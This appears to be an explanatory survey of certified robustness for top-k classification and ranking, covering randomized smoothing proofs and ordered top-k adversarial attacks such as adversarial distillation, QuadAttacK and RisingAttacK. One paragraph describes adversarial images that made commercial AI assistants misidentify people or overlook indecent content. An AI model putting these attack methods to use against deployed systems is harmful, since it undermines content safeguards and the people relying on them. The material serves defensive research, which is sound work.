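# Certified robustness for top-k predictions, rankings and retrieval

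## Classifiers, perturbations and certificates

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning research that seeks to prove, for a given model and input, that no attack altering the input within a stated limit can change a stated property of the output. Most of these proofs concern a classifier's single best label. But many systems return lists, such as five likely labels for an image, ten documents for a search query or a row of recommended films. Since about 2019, researchers have been extending the proofs to lists, and much of that work uses methods from the single-label case.

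### One label or several

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel brightnesses and computes one score for each label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the usual notation. The raw scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities, and the label with the largest number is the prediction. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so sorting the labels by logits or by softmax outputs gives the same ranking.

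A top-k prediction is the first k entries of that ranking. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs with 1,000 labels, researchers often count a prediction as right if the true label is anywhere in the top five, because many of the labels are very similar. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, give the examples of a leopard that a model mistakes for a jaguar and a photograph with two subjects, where the choice of correct label is arbitrary. A search engine similarly scores each stored document against the query, sorts the documents by score, and returns the first k.

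### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input, meant to make a model give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change that most increased a network's error and found that a barely perceptible one was enough to alter the predicted label. The same perturbation could also fool another network trained on different images. Carlini and Wagner later made an ImageNet network misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change invisible to people.

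Adversarial perturbations can still fool recent models. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used a standard attack to compute perturbations on openly available image models, then showed the altered images to commercial assistants, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. In hundreds of attempts to make the assistants misidentify a person or overlook indecent content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

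"Small" needs a definition before anyone can prove anything about it, and there are several in use:

- The l2 size of a perturbation is its ordinary Euclidean length: square the change in every pixel, add up the squares, take the root. Many tiny changes can add up to a small l2 size.
- The l0 size is the number of pixels that differ, however much each one differs. For text, the natural counterpart is the number of changed words.
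- A patch is a connected region, say a square, inside which the attacker may paint anything at all.

(Carlini and Wagner also use the l-infinity size, the largest change to any single pixel.)

An attack that is small by one of these measures can be large by another. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, turning one greyscale pixel from black to white has an l0 size of 1 and an l2 size of 1.0, so a proof against l2 changes of up to 0.5 does not cover it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calculates that the same l2 size allows a change of about 8 brightness steps out of 255 in each of 1,000 pixels. Turning a patch of 50 by 50 pixels from black to white has an l2 size of 50, far beyond any l2 limit in this section.

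That gap matters because changing a few pixels can fool a classifier. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) cites cases in which changing a single pixel changed the label on networks for small images. It also describes a study in which nearly all of 349 people still recognised pictures with up to about 5% of the pixels altered. Patches work on physical scenes too. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes a printed sticker that an attacker can place next to any object. With the sticker on the table, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

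### Why testing against known attacks fell short

The obvious way to check a defence is to attack it. The record of that method is poor.

Defensive distillation is the best-known example of a defense that later attacks broke. It trains one network, then trains a second on the softened output probabilities of the first, which was meant to make the second less sensitive to small changes in the input. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three new attacks, one each for the l0, l2 and l-infinity measures, and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried.

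*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined the nine uncertified defences from a single machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obscuring the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the error fastest. Most attacks follow the gradient, so obscuring it stops them, but the adversarial examples remain for a better attack to find. After that, researchers agreed that an evaluation should be adaptive, meaning that the tester designs the attack for the particular defence. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have been enough to break all thirteen.

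A successful attack puts an upper bound on a model's robustness, as Carlini and Wagner point out. A lower bound requires a proof, because however many attacks fail, the next one may succeed.

A certificate is a proof that, for one input, no perturbation within the stated limit can change the stated property of the output. The certified radius is the perturbation size up to which the certificate holds. The certificate covers every attack within that limit, including those nobody has invented yet. Most practical certificates are conservative, so a method may fail to certify an input that is safe, and a missing certificate is not evidence that a successful attack exists.

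### Randomized smoothing

Robustness is hard to prove for large networks. Exact methods examine the network's internals, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of none that scaled beyond about 100,000 internal units. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by using any classifier, called the base model, to build a new one, called the smoothed model. The guarantee covers only the smoothed model, whose behaviour is easy to bound. Earlier researchers had proposed the idea and proved weaker guarantees, and Cohen and colleagues found the exact radius for Gaussian noise.

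The smoothed model labels an image x by a vote over noisy copies of it. Each copy has fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added independently to every pixel. The base model labels many such copies, and the smoothed model returns the label that the base model gives most often. A label's "label probability" is the chance that the base model outputs it on a noisy copy of x, so the smoothed model picks the label with the largest label probability. The noise is usually much larger than the perturbations in question and masks them.

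Nobody can compute the label probabilities of a neural network exactly, so the certificate rests on a sample. Cohen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most frequent label, A.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often A comes up.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound pA on A's true label probability, using the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard confidence interval for proportions. The bound is wrong with probability at most 0.001.
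4. Whatever probability A lacks is the most that any rival could have, so set the upper bound for the runner-up, pB, to 1 − pA.
5. If pA is above one half, return A and a radius. Otherwise abstain.

The fresh copies in step 2 are there because a sample that has already picked the winner would flatter it.

### Where the radius comes from

The formula relies on Φ(t), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(p), is the value that the variable falls below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

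Now suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ to x. The noisy copies are then centred on x + δ instead of x. Label A had probability at least pA before the shift, and we need to know how low that probability can fall after it.

The base model could be anything, so the region of images that it labels A could have any shape, and the proof has to cover the worst one. At any point z, the ratio of the new cloud's density to the old one's depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. Moving the cloud therefore makes points at the back less probable and points at the front more probable. The worst region for A holds all the points at the back, up to a flat boundary at right angles to δ. If the region had any other shape, swapping a bit of it at the front for a bit at the back that was equally probable under the old cloud would lower A's probability under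 the new one. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, which identifies the regions that best tell two hypotheses apart, in this case the two clouds.

With a flat boundary, only the coordinate along δ matters, and the problem has one dimension. The half-space with probability pA under the old cloud ends at σΦ⁻¹(pA), measured from x in the direction of δ. The new cloud has moved forward by ‖δ‖, the l2 size of the perturbation, so A keeps at least

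Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

For a rival B the worst case is the mirror image, a half-space at the front, and B's probability can rise to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ).

A stays ahead as long as the first quantity is larger than the second. Φ always increases, so it is enough to compare what stands inside the brackets, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.80 and pB = 0.15, then Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.15) is −1.04, so R = 0.25 × 1.88 = 0.47. For a perturbation of size 0.3, A still has a probability of at least 0.59 and B at most 0.33. At 0.47 the two bounds meet, at about 0.46 each, and for larger perturbations the proof no longer guarantees that A stays ahead of B.

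Sampling reduces the certified radius further. If A wins 80,000 of 100,000 runs, the lower bound is about 0.796, and with pB = 1 − pA the radius is about 0.41. If A wins 80 of only 100 runs, the bound drops to about 0.65 and the radius to 0.19, for the same image and model. Even when all 100,000 runs agree, the bound stays slightly below 1, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula is tight. A base model with exactly those flat boundaries would have the same label probabilities, and its smoothed version would fail just beyond R. Certifying a larger l2 radius therefore requires knowing more about the base model than how often it outputs each label. Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so a smoothed model may well be robust beyond its certified radius.

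### What the certificates are worth in practice

Certified accuracy, the usual score, is the share of test images that the smoothed model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which destroys image detail. Ordinary accuracy was 67% for the model with the best result at 0.5 and 44% for the one with the best result at 3.0.

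Better base models have since raised the figures, mostly at small radii. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, in front of an ordinary classifier to clean each noisy copy first. This certified 71% at radius 0.5 and 13% at radius 3.0, the latter barely more than in 2019. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to both denoise and classify. They reported average gains of 5.3% over the diffusion approach, and up to 11.6% at larger radii, using about one 85th of the computation.

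*LipNeXt* (2026), which uses a rival method with deterministic proofs, raises two objections to smoothing. The guarantee is only probabilistic, and each image takes thousands or tens of thousands of model runs. The first objection matters more at scale. An error rate of at most 0.1% matters little for a single photograph, but a service that certified a million answers could be wrong about up to a thousand. The second objection is weakening. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculation and certifies nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy.

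Certifying a list adds a statistical difficulty, because a proof about several labels may need bounds on several label probabilities at once. The simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among all the labels (a thousand on ImageNet), which widens every interval. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) divides the error among the equivalent of three to five labels, with no extra model runs.

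The certificate applies to the smoothed model, so the base model on its own has no guarantee. Just inside the certified radius, an attacker can also make the vote so close that the sampled version abstains most of the time. When it abstains, the user gets no answer, even though the smoothed model's label has not changed.

### Five guarantees for a list

With one label it is clear what "unchanged" means. With a list it isn't. Suppose a search engine scores five documents for a query, A at 0.90, B at 0.70, C at 0.66, D at 0.50 and E at 0.47, and returns the top three. Suppose also that A, B and C are the correct results. An attacker alters the query a little, and every score may move up or down. How far the scores can move before something breaks depends on what one wants to keep:

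| Guarantee | What stays true of the top three | Holds while every score moves by less than |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A, B, C in that order | 0.02 |
| Set | exactly A, B and C, in any order | 0.08 |
| Membership of C | C is somewhere among them | 0.08 |
| Membership of B | B is somewhere among them | 0.10 |
| Overlap of two | at least two of the correct items are among them | 0.115 |
| Membership of A | A is somewhere among them | 0.20 |

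An order guarantee implies the set guarantee, and the set guarantee implies membership for each member. Conversely, guaranteeing membership for all k items at once guarantees the set, because k items fill k places. The set therefore has the same threshold as its weakest member, C. Order is much more fragile here, since B and C are only 0.04 apart and can swap places under a much smaller perturbation than D needs to overtake either of them.

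Overlap can be guaranteed even when the membership of individual documents is not. When scores can move by 0.11, either B or C may drop out of the top three, so neither has a membership guarantee. They cannot both drop out, because E would then have to overtake B. At least two of the three correct documents will therefore stay in the top three, but we can't tell in advance which two.

A guarantee for one k also does not carry over to another. If scores can move by 0.05, the top document and the set of the top three are fixed, but the top two may be A and B or A and C. Leino and Fredrikson make the same point with a three-label classifier whose top label is secure but whose top two are not. Their formal definition of the set guarantee requires the set of the k highest-scoring labels at x to be the same at every x′ within distance ε. They prefer this guarantee to membership because any of the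 k labels could be the right one, so all of them deserve protection. Membership requires someone to name a label first. Tests use the true label, which a system in use does not have.

Smoothing gives such limits for every label at once. By the half-space argument, a label probability p stays between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ), and one can compare these ranges label by label, as in the table. In *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) derived a sharper radius for top-k membership, which reduces to the formula above when k is 1.

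The exclusion guarantee concerns a different attacker, who edits a stored item rather than the query. It holds if the attacker cannot move any item ranked below k into the top k by editing that item. In the example, the owner of D would have to raise its score by 0.16 to match C's score, and the owner of E would have to raise its score by 0.19. If each document's score depends only on the query and its own text, keeping D and E out also preserves the order of the top three, because A, B and C are unchanged. The guarantee gives no protection against an attacker who controls the text of A.

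## Attacks on the whole list, and what a top-1 certificate leaves open

Most attacks on classifiers try to change the first label, and a top-1 certificate proves that no attack within its radius can do so. But an attacker may also want to change the rest of the list, and since 2019 researchers have built attacks on whole lists. The most demanding is the ordered top-k attack, in which the attacker chooses both the k labels the classifier returns and their order.

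### Three goals for an attacker

Take an image whose true label the classifier ranks first. An attacker may want to:

- replace the first label, which requires one other label to outscore the true one;
- push the true label out of the top k, which requires k other labels to outscore it;
- dictate the list, which requires k chosen wrong labels to come out in the chosen order, ahead of everything else.

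Dictating a list of five wrong labels also pushes the true label out of the top five, and pushing it out of the top five also removes it from first place. The reverse doesn't hold. Dictating the list therefore takes at least as large a perturbation as pushing the true label out of the top five, which takes at least as large a perturbation as replacing the first label.

As k grows, pushing the true label out of the top k gets harder, while getting a chosen label in gets easier, as Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses the second goal to score an attack on generated images. In one setting, the attack put its chosen label in the top five of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, for 99.5% of the 589 images that did not already have it there.

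Replacing the first label often does little to the rest of the list. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, ran Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack on ResNet-50 and measured the true label's new rank. The attack replaced the first label every time, but the true label stayed in the top five for 87% of the images, with an average rank of 2.6. This attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, which does not require pushing the true label any further down. Two cruder attacks pushed the true label to an average rank of 300 to 400, but with perturbations more than twenty times as large.

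An attacker who wants to push the true label out of the top k needs a different objective. The method in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) finds, for each of the k highest-scoring labels, the direction in which its score rises fastest relative to the true label's. It scales these directions to equal length, adds them, moves the image along the sum, and repeats until the true label has left the top k. Zhang, Benz and colleagues instead lower the true label's score relative to the average score of all labels, because the usual objectives mainly reward fooling the network quickly.

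Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, measured two of these goals under the same conditions. Their attack is black-box, meaning it can only submit images to the model and read the probability of every label. The table gives the attack's success rates on ResNet-50 with 30,000 submissions per image and an l2 limit of 2.

| k | True label pushed out of the top k | Chosen set of k labels forced, in any order |
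|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 62.4% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 39.1% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 26.5% |
| 4 | 92.6% | 15.7% |

An attacker who only wants to push the true label out of the top four can use whichever of about 41 billion sets of four wrong labels is closest, while one who wants to force a chosen set has only that set to aim for. The test still favored the attacker somewhat, because the chosen labels came from the classifier's own top-k prediction for another photograph and so were known to occur together. Requiring a particular order narrows the target further, since four labels have 24 possible orders and ten have 3.6 million.

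### The ordered attack as an optimization problem

Zhang and Wu were the first to study the ordered version. Write z_c(x) for the logit of label c on image x, and t1, …, tk for the attacker's list, which leaves out the true label. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ with the smallest l2 size such that

z_t1(x + δ) > z_t2(x + δ) > … > z_tk(x + δ),

z_tk(x + δ) > z_j(x + δ) for every label j that is not on the list,

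and every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1.

With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, this comes to 999 inequalities for any k, with k − 1 for the order and 1,000 − k to keep the other labels below the list. Raising one logit far enough satisfies them all when k = 1, but when k = 30, thirty logits must be in descending order above the other 970.

The attack is white-box, so the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. But no standard solver can handle the inequalities directly, because the logits depend on the pixels through many nonlinear layers. The attacker therefore usually replaces the inequalities with a loss, a single number that falls as the list gets closer to the desired one, and minimises the size of δ plus λ times the loss, trying several values of λ.

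As a baseline, Zhang and Wu extended Carlini and Wagner's loss to lists. For each position i, they add the amount by which the strongest label not yet placed outscores the target label t_i. The total is zero once the list is right.

### Adversarial distillation

In Zhang and Wu's own method, adversarial distillation, the attacker chooses a complete set of output probabilities and changes the image until the network produces something close to them. The name comes from network distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's output probabilities.

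The first target gets a logit of 10, and each later target gets 0.3 less than the one before it. In the simplest version, every other label gets a logit of about zero. After the softmax, a list of five has target probabilities of roughly 33%, 24%, 18%, 13% and 10%, which leaves about 1.5% for the other 995 labels together. A variant gives higher logits to labels whose names are close in meaning to the targets. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

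For the main test, Zhang and Wu took 1,000 ImageNet images and drew five wrong labels at random, in random order. They tried nine values of λ, with either 30 or 1,000 optimization steps for each:

| Network and steps | Extended Carlini-Wagner loss: success, l2 size | Adversarial distillation: success, l2 size |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 30 steps | 29%, 7.94 | 81%, 5.13 |
| ResNet-50, 1,000 steps | 100%, 2.16 | 100%, 1.35 |
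| DenseNet-121, 30 steps | 74%, 7.65 | 93%, 3.57 |
| DenseNet-121, 1,000 steps | 100%, 1.89 | 100%, 1.29 |

With the longer search, forcing a single chosen label on ResNet-50 took a perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.47 on average, and forcing five labels in order took about three times that, 1.35. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 colour values, the larger perturbation would still change each value by less than one brightness step out of 255.

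An attacker also needs a smaller perturbation to produce a plausible-looking false list than an absurd one. When the targets were the five wrong labels that ResNet-50 already ranked highest, an l2 size of 0.65 was enough. The five lowest-ranked labels required 1.47.

### QuadAttacK and its successor

Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, argued that both of these losses can undo progress already made. Suppose there are five labels, the attacker wants the list 2, 3, 1, and the current ranking is 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The three targets are already in the right relative order, so the attack only needs to move labels 4 and 5 below them. The extended Carlini-Wagner loss instead pulls up all three targets at once, and the next ranking may be 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. Adversarial distillation has a similar flaw, and it also prescribes scores for labels outside the list, whose order doesn't matter to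 the attacker.

QuadAttacK keeps the inequalities and does without a made-up loss. It relies on the fact that the last layer of these classifiers is linear. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers, the feature vector, and each logit is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. In terms of the feature vector, then, every inequality in the attack is linear. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

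1. Compute the feature vector of the current image.
2. Find the nearest feature vector that satisfies all the inequalities with a little room to spare. Minimising a squared distance under linear inequalities is a quadratic program, which standard software solves exactly.
3. Use the gradient to change the pixels a little, so that the image's feature vector moves towards that point while the perturbation stays small.

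The attack repeats this 30 or 60 times. The quadratic program makes each step about 13 times slower than a step of adversarial distillation on ResNet-50, but each step is more effective. With one value of λ and 60 steps, QuadAttacK forced ten random labels in order on 99.8% of images, against 10% for adversarial distillation. For fifteen labels it succeeded on 94%, while the older methods failed on every image. For twenty, it succeeded on 25% with ResNet-50, 92% with DenseNet-121, and 60% and 75% with the vision transformers ViT-B and DeiT-S, using perturbations with l2 sizes between 7 and 9. A longer search over nine values of λ shrinks the perturbation considerably, to an l2 size of 1.94 for ten labels on ResNet-50.

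In step 3, a small move of the feature vector may still need a large change to the pixels. The next attack, RisingAttacK, works on the pixels directly. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, replace the whole network with a linear approximation around the current image, which makes the inequalities linear in the pixels. They solve for the smallest change that satisfies them, apply it to the image, and repeat with a new approximation. To limit the computation, they track only the k targets and the 5k strongest other labels individually and group the rest. They also search only the directions in image space that affect the tracked scores. For a list of thirty, this leaves 180 unknowns instead of 150,528.

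Their results on ResNet-50, with 60 steps for both attacks and random target labels:

| Length of the list | QuadAttacK: success, l2 size | RisingAttacK: success, l2 size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.96%, 1.44 | 99.92%, 0.61 |
| 5 | 99.7%, 4.00 | 95.6%, 1.15 |
| 10 | 98.7%, 6.52 | 99.4%, 2.08 |
| 20 | 83.4%, 10.09 | 83.1%, 3.75 |
| 30 | 20.8%, 11.81 | 66.4%, 7.03 |

QuadAttacK does much better on twenty labels here than in 2023, probably because the two papers used differently trained copies of ResNet-50. In one example, the model labels a photograph of a redshank, a wading bird, as "mask", "analog clock", "slide rule" and 27 more unrelated labels in the prescribed order. On ViT-B, RisingAttacK produced the thirty prescribed labels for 95% of images. With five labels on ViT-B, however, it succeeded on 57% of images, while QuadAttacK succeeded on 99.8% with perturbations three times as large.

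All of these ordered attacks need the model's weights, and QuadAttacK reports that its perturbations do not transfer easily from one network to another. The attacked networks also had no defence, so the l2 sizes show how small a perturbation can rewrite the list of an ordinary classifier, and they can't be compared directly with the certified radii of smoothed models.

### What a top-1 certificate implies

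Suppose a smoothed model has a top-1 certificate of radius R for an image, and the certified label is the true one. Within R, an attacker cannot achieve any of the three goals above, because each requires a wrong label to rank first.

A top-1 certificate also guarantees that the certified label stays in the top k for every k, since a label in first place is in every top k. Certified top-k accuracy is therefore never lower than certified top-1 accuracy. For example, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, so the same model's certified top-five accuracy at that radius is at least 49%.

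For k above 1, a top-1 certificate guarantees neither the set nor the order of the top-k list, because positions 2 to k may change completely. An attacker can leave the true label in first place and choose the labels below it. To set up this attack, the attacker only has to put the true label first in the optimization problem's target list. Zhang and Wu and their successors leave the true label out of their target lists, so their success rates don't measure this attack.

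If the true label ranks second, a top-1 certificate proves only that a wrong label will stay first. The certificate is the same whether the true label is securely in the top five or close to dropping out.

### An example with three labels

Suppose the base model, run on noisy copies of an image, outputs label A with probability 0.60, B with 0.25 and C with 0.15. The smoothed model's list, sorted by label probability, is A, B, C. The radius formula for the winner gives

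(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.60) − Φ⁻¹(0.25)) = (σ/2)(0.253 + 0.674) ≈ 0.46σ.

The same comparison between B and C gives

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.25) − Φ⁻¹(0.15)) = (σ/2)(−0.674 + 1.036) ≈ 0.18σ.

With σ = 0.5, A is safe up to an l2 size of 0.23, but B and C can swap places beyond 0.09. If the system returns two labels, its answer can therefore change from A and B to A and C well inside the top-1 certified radius.

A simple base model shows that this can really happen. Let the label depend only on how far a noisy copy lies from the original image in the attacker's direction. The model outputs B if the copy lies more than 0.674σ behind the image, C if it lies more than 1.036σ ahead, and A in between. These regions have exactly the probabilities above. As the attacker moves the image forward, the label probabilities change like this:

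| l2 size of the perturbation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.18σ | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.30σ | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 0.46σ | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

A's share hardly changes, so someone who monitored only the winner would see nothing unusual. As with the top-1 radius, a real network may be more robust than this worst case.

The standard sampling procedure provides even less information about the list. It combines B and C into a single runner-up with probability 0.40, so it gives no estimate for either one. This also reduces A's radius to about 0.25σ, which is still larger than the perturbation at which B and C can swap.

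Higher confidence in the top label doesn't make the order of the other labels more robust either. With label probabilities of 0.99, 0.004 and 0.003, the top label is safe up to 2.49σ, but the second and third labels can swap beyond 0.05σ. The base model predicts one label per noisy copy, so when nearly all the predictions are the top label, very few are left to separate the rest.

### Where people read more than the first result

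How much the lower positions matter depends on who reads them. Reza and colleagues note that people or programs use several labels in web search, image annotation, recommendation and the commercial image-recognition services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Paniagua and colleagues imagine a medical tool that sorts patients into seven levels of cancer risk. To delay treatment, an attacker could change "very high" to "moderate, low, minimal", which looks natural. An attack that ignored the order might produce "low, very high, minimal", which could arouse suspicion.

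A search may have several correct results, and a certificate for the first result covers only one of them. Lower positions can also be easier to attack. In text search, changing one word can move a document in the ranking, and *One Word is Enough* (2026) found that documents in the middle were the most vulnerable. Some recent tests still cover only the first result. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies systems that identify where a photo was taken by finding similar stored images. It counts an attack as successful when the first result is no longer correct, and it tests robustness without certifying it.

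In product recognition, the true label may rank second. Suppose a shopping app matches a customer's photo to its catalogue and gives the wrong shoe a label probability of 0.45, the right one 0.40, and every other product at most 0.05. A customer who sees the top two results will find the right shoe. Standard smoothing abstains because no label has a probability above one half. But by the half-space argument, no other product can overtake either shoe under a perturbation smaller than about 0.70σ, so the right shoe provably stays in the top two.

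## Keeping a label in the top k under small changes to the whole image

Jia and colleagues presented the first certificate for top-k predictions at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2020. For a given image, label and k, it provides an l2 radius within which the label provably stays somewhere in a smoothed model's top k. The attacker may change every pixel, as long as the perturbation as a whole stays within that radius.

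The smoothed model's top k are the k labels with the largest label probabilities. Only the label that the base model ranks first on each noisy copy counts toward these probabilities. If the base model ranks "jaguar" first and "leopard" second on every noisy copy, "leopard" has a label probability of zero.

### The theorem

To push a label out of the top k, an attacker has to get k other labels above it. Suppose p is a lower bound on the label's probability, and every rival has an upper bound. Pick the k rivals with the largest upper bounds, and let P_t be the sum of the t smallest of those k bounds. P_1 is then the bound for the weakest of the k rivals alone, and P_k is the sum for all of them. Jia and colleagues prove that the label stays in the top k under every perturbation with an l2 size below R, where R is the only solution of

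Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) = min over t = 1, …, k of Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_t) + R/σ) / t.

The left side is the half-space lower bound on the label's probability after the attack. The right side is an upper bound on the probability of the weakest of the k rivals. When k = 1, the minimum has only one term, and R is the top-1 radius.

The proof goes as follows:

1. The label leaves the top k only if k rivals reach at least its probability. It is therefore enough to show that in any group of k rivals, at least one stays below the label.
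2. Take any t rivals from the group and treat "the base model outputs one of these t labels" as a single event. By the half-space argument, a perturbation δ can raise the probability of that event to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) + ‖δ‖/σ), where P is the sum of their upper bounds.
3. The base model outputs one label per noisy copy, so the t rivals have to share this probability. The weakest of them gets at most the average, which is the joint probability divided by t. The weakest of the whole group can't do better than the weakest of these t.
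4. This gives a valid bound for every choice of t rivals, so use the smallest. For a given t, it comes from the t rivals with the lowest upper bounds. Which t gives the smallest bound depends on the probabilities, hence the minimum in the theorem.
5. The attacker may choose any k rivals. The bound is highest for the k rivals with the largest upper bounds, so a radius that works against them works against every other group.

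As the perturbation grows, the label's lower bound falls and the bound on the weakest rival rises. They meet at exactly one size, R.

### Why the rivals have to share

Take k = 2, a label with probability 0.60, and two rivals with 0.20 each. Comparing the label with each rival separately, by the top-1 formula, gives

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.60) − Φ⁻¹(0.20)) = (σ/2)(0.253 + 0.842) ≈ 0.55σ.

Beyond that size, either rival could overtake the label. But the label leaves the top two only if both overtake it, and the bound for t = 2 rules this out up to 0.68σ:

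| l2 size of the perturbation | Label, at least | Both rivals together, at most | Weaker rival, at most | One rival on its own, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.30σ | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 0.55σ | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 0.68σ | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

A single rival can become as probable as the label at a shift of 0.55σ, but only if its region lies entirely at the front, where the shifted cloud is densest. The other rival would need the same space, so the two cannot both match the label at that shift.

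The average is sometimes the worse bound, though. In the previous section's shopping example, the right shoe had a label probability of 0.40, the wrong shoe 0.45, and every other product at most 0.05. For the top two, the term with t = 2 certifies the right shoe only up to about 0.26σ, because the wrong shoe's high probability raises the average. The term with t = 1 uses only the weaker rival, at 0.05, and certifies 0.70σ. Each value of t gives a valid radius, and the theorem uses the largest.

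### A formula that needs only one probability

Sometimes p is the only probability with a good estimate. The rivals then share at most 1 − p, however many of them there are. So P_t equals 1 − p for every t, and the minimum falls at t = k. Write q for the label's lower bound after the attack, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ). The label's half-space and the rivals' half-space together fill the whole of space, so the rivals' joint bound is exactly 1 − q. The theorem's equation becomes q = (1 − q)/k, which gives q = 1/(k + 1), and solving for R gives

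R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1/(k + 1))).

This is positive whenever p is above 1/(k + 1). For k = 5, a label with more than a sixth of the total probability must be in the top five, because if five other labels matched it, the six would add up to more than one. The corresponding top-1 formula requires a label probability above one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* describes the usual way around that limit, which is to use a separate bound for the runner-up. This can certify a first label with less than half of the votes.

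The second column of the table below gives the radius for p = 0.60. The third gives the label probability needed to certify a radius of 0.5 when σ is 0.5.

| k | Radius for p = 0.60 | p needed for radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25σ | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.68σ | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.93σ | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.22σ | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.59σ | 0.37 |

Raising k from 1 to 5 adds 0.97σ to the certified radius regardless of p, and raising it from 5 to 10 adds only another 0.37σ. The extra 0.97σ is almost the entire radius for a label that barely wins a majority of the votes, but a modest addition to an already large radius for one that wins nearly all of them.

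### Whether a better radius is possible

Jia and colleagues also prove that the radius is tight, under two conditions on the bounds:

- p plus the upper bounds of the k strongest rivals is at most 1;
- p plus the upper bounds of all rivals is at least 1.

If both hold, then for any perturbation larger than R, some base model satisfies all the bounds but has a smoothed version that drops the label from its top k. So no one can certify a larger l2 radius with Gaussian noise from these bounds alone.

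In the worst case for a label at 0.60 and two rivals at 0.20 each, the base model outputs the label everywhere behind a flat boundary that lies 0.253σ ahead of the image in the attacker's direction. A flat cut parallel to that direction splits the space in front of the boundary into left and right halves, and the model outputs one rival in each half. Moving the image forward raises both rivals' probabilities equally. At 0.68σ all three labels have a probability of one third, and any further movement puts both rivals ahead.

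When the rivals have unequal bounds, the proof cuts the space in front of the boundary into slabs perpendicular to the attacker's direction and assigns them to the rivals one at a time. It slides each slab forwards or backwards until the rival has exactly its permitted probability before the attack and at least the critical probability after it. The first condition on the bounds ensures there is room for all k regions. The second ensures the remaining labels can fill the rest of the space without exceeding their own bounds.

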